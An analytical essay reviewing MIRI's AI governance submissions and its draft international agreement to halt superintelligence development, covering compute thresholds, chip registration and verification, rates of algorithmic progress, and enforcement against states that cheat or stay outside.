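The National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) draft of AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, mentioned misaligned goals only under "Human-AI Configuration", a category that also covers problems such as people relying too much on AI. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI's main request was a separate misalignment category, because a system can pursue the wrong goal whether or not people are interacting with it. MIRI also asked that nobody assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure. The final version, released that July, had 12 risks and over 200 suggested actions, but no separate category for misalignment.

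NIST's AI 800-1 is guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. MIRI (2024) wanted NIST to be franker in the draft about how uncertain capability tests are, and less optimistic about what developers could achieve. It also wanted outsiders to review the risk thresholds that companies set, and suggested expressing these in numbers, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. MIRI acknowledged that there is no good way to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which is a weakness by the team's own method. For the most severe risks, it therefore recommended an independently assessed case for safety.

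A second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the added guidance for companies along the AI supply chain in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), and saw several changes in line with its earlier advice. SIIA, a software industry association, had also asked NIST to recognize the limits of measurement, so MIRI could not claim sole credit if NIST became more open about uncertainty. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a catalogue entry from that September, still lists the guidance as a draft.

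The Commerce Department proposed a binding rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. Owners of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough networking, would report too.

The rule depends on companies knowing their plans six months ahead and on training compute indicating how dangerous a model is. MIRI doubted both assumptions, and recommended that companies report any unplanned large run promptly, for example within a business week, and that the department update the thresholds regularly. At the time, the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a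 10^26 run with an eighth of the compute and stay well below the threshold.

MIRI also wanted the department to ask how operators would shut down a cluster in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the power took three hours because there was no universal switch. The answers would be useful for an Off Switch as well as for fire safety.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, supported the rule in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) because the rule would let the government see test results and training plans. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. The department had proposed the rule to carry out a directive in the 2023 executive order, which was revoked in 2025.

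The team's other submissions in spring 2024 were on similar subjects. It told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that developers should publish a model's weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. The agency received 362 comments, including the team's, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The team advised OMB to have vendors and agencies assess risks separately, since a vendor may want to understate them. It also sent the United Nations feedback on the interim report *Governing AI for Humanity*, according to MIRI's May newsletter. There is no good evidence that any of these submissions changed a rule.

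### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who refused, or who deployed a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

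A member of MIRI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), called the bill "a big step in the right direction" and praised its attention to loss of control and superintelligence, but identified two gaps. The bill doesn't require the department to plan for superintelligence projects abroad, and it doesn't require developers to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally.

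The second criticism is mostly right. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't cover internal use. But its definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could perhaps ask a company for information that early, though the company wouldn't have to volunteer it.

By Barnett and Thiergart's standards, the bill handles misuse well because it requires test teams with expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers'. It is weaker on what happens after a test, because a developer that has taken part and supplied what the department requested may deploy whatever the results. The bill also doesn't require anyone to state the assumptions behind a reassuring result. The department couldn't change the compute threshold without a resolution of approval from Congress, so the regular updates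 MIRI recommended to the Commerce Department would be difficult. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

The bill would add outside assessors only "to the extent feasible". The 2026 *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* proposal calls for independent assessment where consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten honest review. Tests of frontier models arguably meet all three conditions. Government evaluators with a model's weights could train it further and look for hidden abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend for auditors, but the bill doesn't guarantee outside assessors the same access. It also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out.

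## Designing limits and checks for an international halt

The Technical Governance Team's largest line of work is the design of an international halt to advanced AI development. The team worked first on verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries could verify each other's claims about three example policy goals. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would help governments to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do.

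*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for halting or restricting AI. Every plan needs substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or restrictions on manufacturing. Most also need developers to keep their models secure, because governments may be unable to control models that have spread widely. Most plans depend on measures that are far from ready.

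Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then drafted a 15-article treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and adjust the rules. The numbers in the draft are the team's best guesses, and negotiators would revise them.

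### What the draft limits

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting threshold. Some models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

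Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The team would rather limit what models can do, but evaluations can't establish a model's capabilities before it is trained. It set the compute thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute building ASI would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes this choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build ASI with the algorithms and data available when the halt begins.

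The draft also restricts where AI chips can be kept. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia data centre chips) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

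A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register. The time it needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the cluster's speed, which is the number of chips times the peak speed of each chip times the share of that speed it achieves. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI. If the chips achieve half of that, the 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

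Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size partly because two years is an impractically long time for a training run. The limit does less to prevent further training of existing models, because an unregistered cluster running at the same speed would reach the 10^23 threshold in about 73 days. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 threshold in under three hours, so inspectors would have to find the largest clusters first.

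### Why fixed thresholds wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages.

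The method combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the author identified the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute needed for that score. A weighted average of the slopes, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

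The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

After two years at the highest rate, 16 unregistered H100s could train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model in about three weeks, compared with about 22 years at the lowest rate. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the draft, so the thresholds could become much less effective before anyone signed.

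The estimate is uncertain, with results for individual scores ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the weighted average and the same median as before, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because newer models use more compute when they answer. But their forecasts for one level of ability were not far apart, with the author expecting a 20-fold fall over the next year and the reader about 13-fold.

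Others give lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and stresses that all such estimates are very uncertain.

MIRI's figure also measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached, which is narrower than progress towards ASI. Developers can catch up partly by training new models on the output of stronger ones, but no ASI exists yet to copy. The figure is therefore a better guide to how fast today's abilities would spread during a halt than to how soon 10^24 FLOP would be enough for ASI.

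The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds. In an emergency its head could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Inspectors would also have to watch for smaller clusters. At 3-fold a year, the limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and two after the second. At 60-fold it would fall below one chip within a year, so inspectors would be looking for individual computers.

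### Restricting research

To slow this erosion, Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which governments would have to ban anyone from funding, teaching or publishing. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

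A study by Barnett (2025), who co-wrote the draft, supports the view that limits on compute are not enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he catalogued 36 pre-training advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Half of them could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

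Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, so researchers could have made many of these advances in places that inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. The count doesn't show how much progress would have survived such a limit, because a few advances may account for most of the gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more resource-intensive advances doubled each year, so a limit might stop a larger share of future advances.

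Even a well-enforced ban on new algorithms might not stop the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Epoch AI suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of this fall. MIRI expects its research controls to limit improvements in data only to some extent.

To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a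 new approach unnoticed. This is probably the weakest part of the draft, because inspectors can't detect a small group's research as easily as they can count chips.

It would also be among the most controversial. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

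### Finding the chips

Governments can already find large data centres. Satellites can detect the buildings, their waste heat and their power lines, and chip makers have sales records. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

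The draft's timetable reflects this difficulty. The main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix schedules registration of the smallest ones for the second year.

Tracking new chips should be easier because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. But monitoring the factories would not account for chips already sold, and finding those matters just as much. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A government that gathered even 10,000 H100s at a hidden site could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

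### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must confirm that the owner is not using them for forbidden training. The methods available now are mostly physical, such as resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If these can't give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Security features built into chips could eventually replace much of this work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to withstand covert tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress towards them.

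Limits on the links between chips are closer to being ready for use. Machines training one model together must keep exchanging updates, but each copy of a finished model can run almost independently. A cap on traffic between machines should therefore block large-scale training while still letting a company run finished models for its customers.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype built under Scher's supervision, using two linked machines with two chips each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Generating text, images or video needed no more than one megabyte per second, except briefly while a model was loading at the start. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the method is simple to set up and withstands basic attempts to get round it, but that it has major downsides and their test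 was unrealistic in several ways. Four older chips are not representative of a modern data centre. In the simplest version, the operator also vouches for its own traffic reports, so a rival government would want stronger proof.

The team and its fellows published several related studies in 2026, which are listed on MIRI's blog. One is about trusted execution environments, protected areas of hardware that might let inspectors monitor a chip without seeing its owner's data. Another surveys side channels, which are unintended signals that can leak information from a data centre, and defences that engineers could add to existing buildings. Both address the fear that inspections would become a cover for spying. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines such ideas into a monitoring system for rival states, which could be added to existing chips. The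 paper is a working draft, and he asks engineers and policy experts to point out errors.

The other two studies examine threats to the thresholds themselves. One covers whether developers could secretly spread a training run over many sites during a halt. The other covers inference scaling, or getting better results from a finished model by giving it more compute when it answers. The more developers rely on inference scaling, the less a limit on training compute constrains what a model can do.

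Scher and colleagues also say inspectors would find it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is running existing models to do dangerous work, such as AI research. They thought checking inference was less pressing because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI. Models have become much more capable since then, so a halt that started now might need both kinds of check.

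### When a state cheats or stays outside

If one country suspects another of cheating, the draft gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then call a challenge inspection, and the accused country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring the country to give up hardware, or calling for sanctions.

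Under this procedure, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, where inspections matter most. Every council member must agree to an inspection, and the draft has no rule that excludes the accused from the decision. Checking compliance between those two would depend on what their intelligence services can discover and on whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum. A refusal would still be grounds for suspicion, since a government that was complying would have reasons to allow the inspection.

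As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at ASI could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was over. Other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards.

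Countries that never signed would be subject to the same measures. Scher and colleagues think a halt has to be global, because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, which would give them a reason to join. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender its large clusters or disable them under supervision.

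Denying chips to outsiders seems workable as long as the United States, China and the main chip-making countries cooperate. The threat of force is harder to defend. A state that never signed has not agreed to accept air strikes on its territory as enforcement, so it could treat one as an attack, and it might have nuclear weapons. The team rates the halt's risk of war as low in its comparison of four scenarios, but that rating assumes countries already cooperate. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the threat implicit, as similar ones often do, but think that stating it explicitly makes the agreement more effective. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

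### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues gave the agreement no end date. Some critics accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues rejected a short pause because, they argue, systems able to solve alignment might not be trustworthy, and nobody has shown how to get reliable work out of untrustworthy ones. Governments could still lift the restrictions if alignment researchers built up a long record of success.

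The larger obstacle is that no government has proposed anything like this. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and they repeated this when they published the draft in conference proceedings in July (Scher and colleagues, 2026). This seems optimistic, particularly for small clusters, given how low that version leaves the thresholds and how uncertain the rate of progress is.

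Better checks might make governments more willing to agree to a halt. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could put some checks in place in about a year, and that a second year might allow more robust security features on chips. It warns that these checks might fail if the agreement starts when AI is already inventing new algorithms quickly.

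Waiting for better checks is also risky, as the reader of Baker's essay who recalled the nuclear test ban talks warned. If negotiators insisted that inspectors find every cluster of 17 chips, opponents of an AI agreement could dismiss any lesser system as inadequate.

Scher and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which the United States and China would first share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. They point out that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with data centres of more than 10,000 chips and cover smaller clusters later. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would be safe only as long as small clusters cannot train dangerous models.
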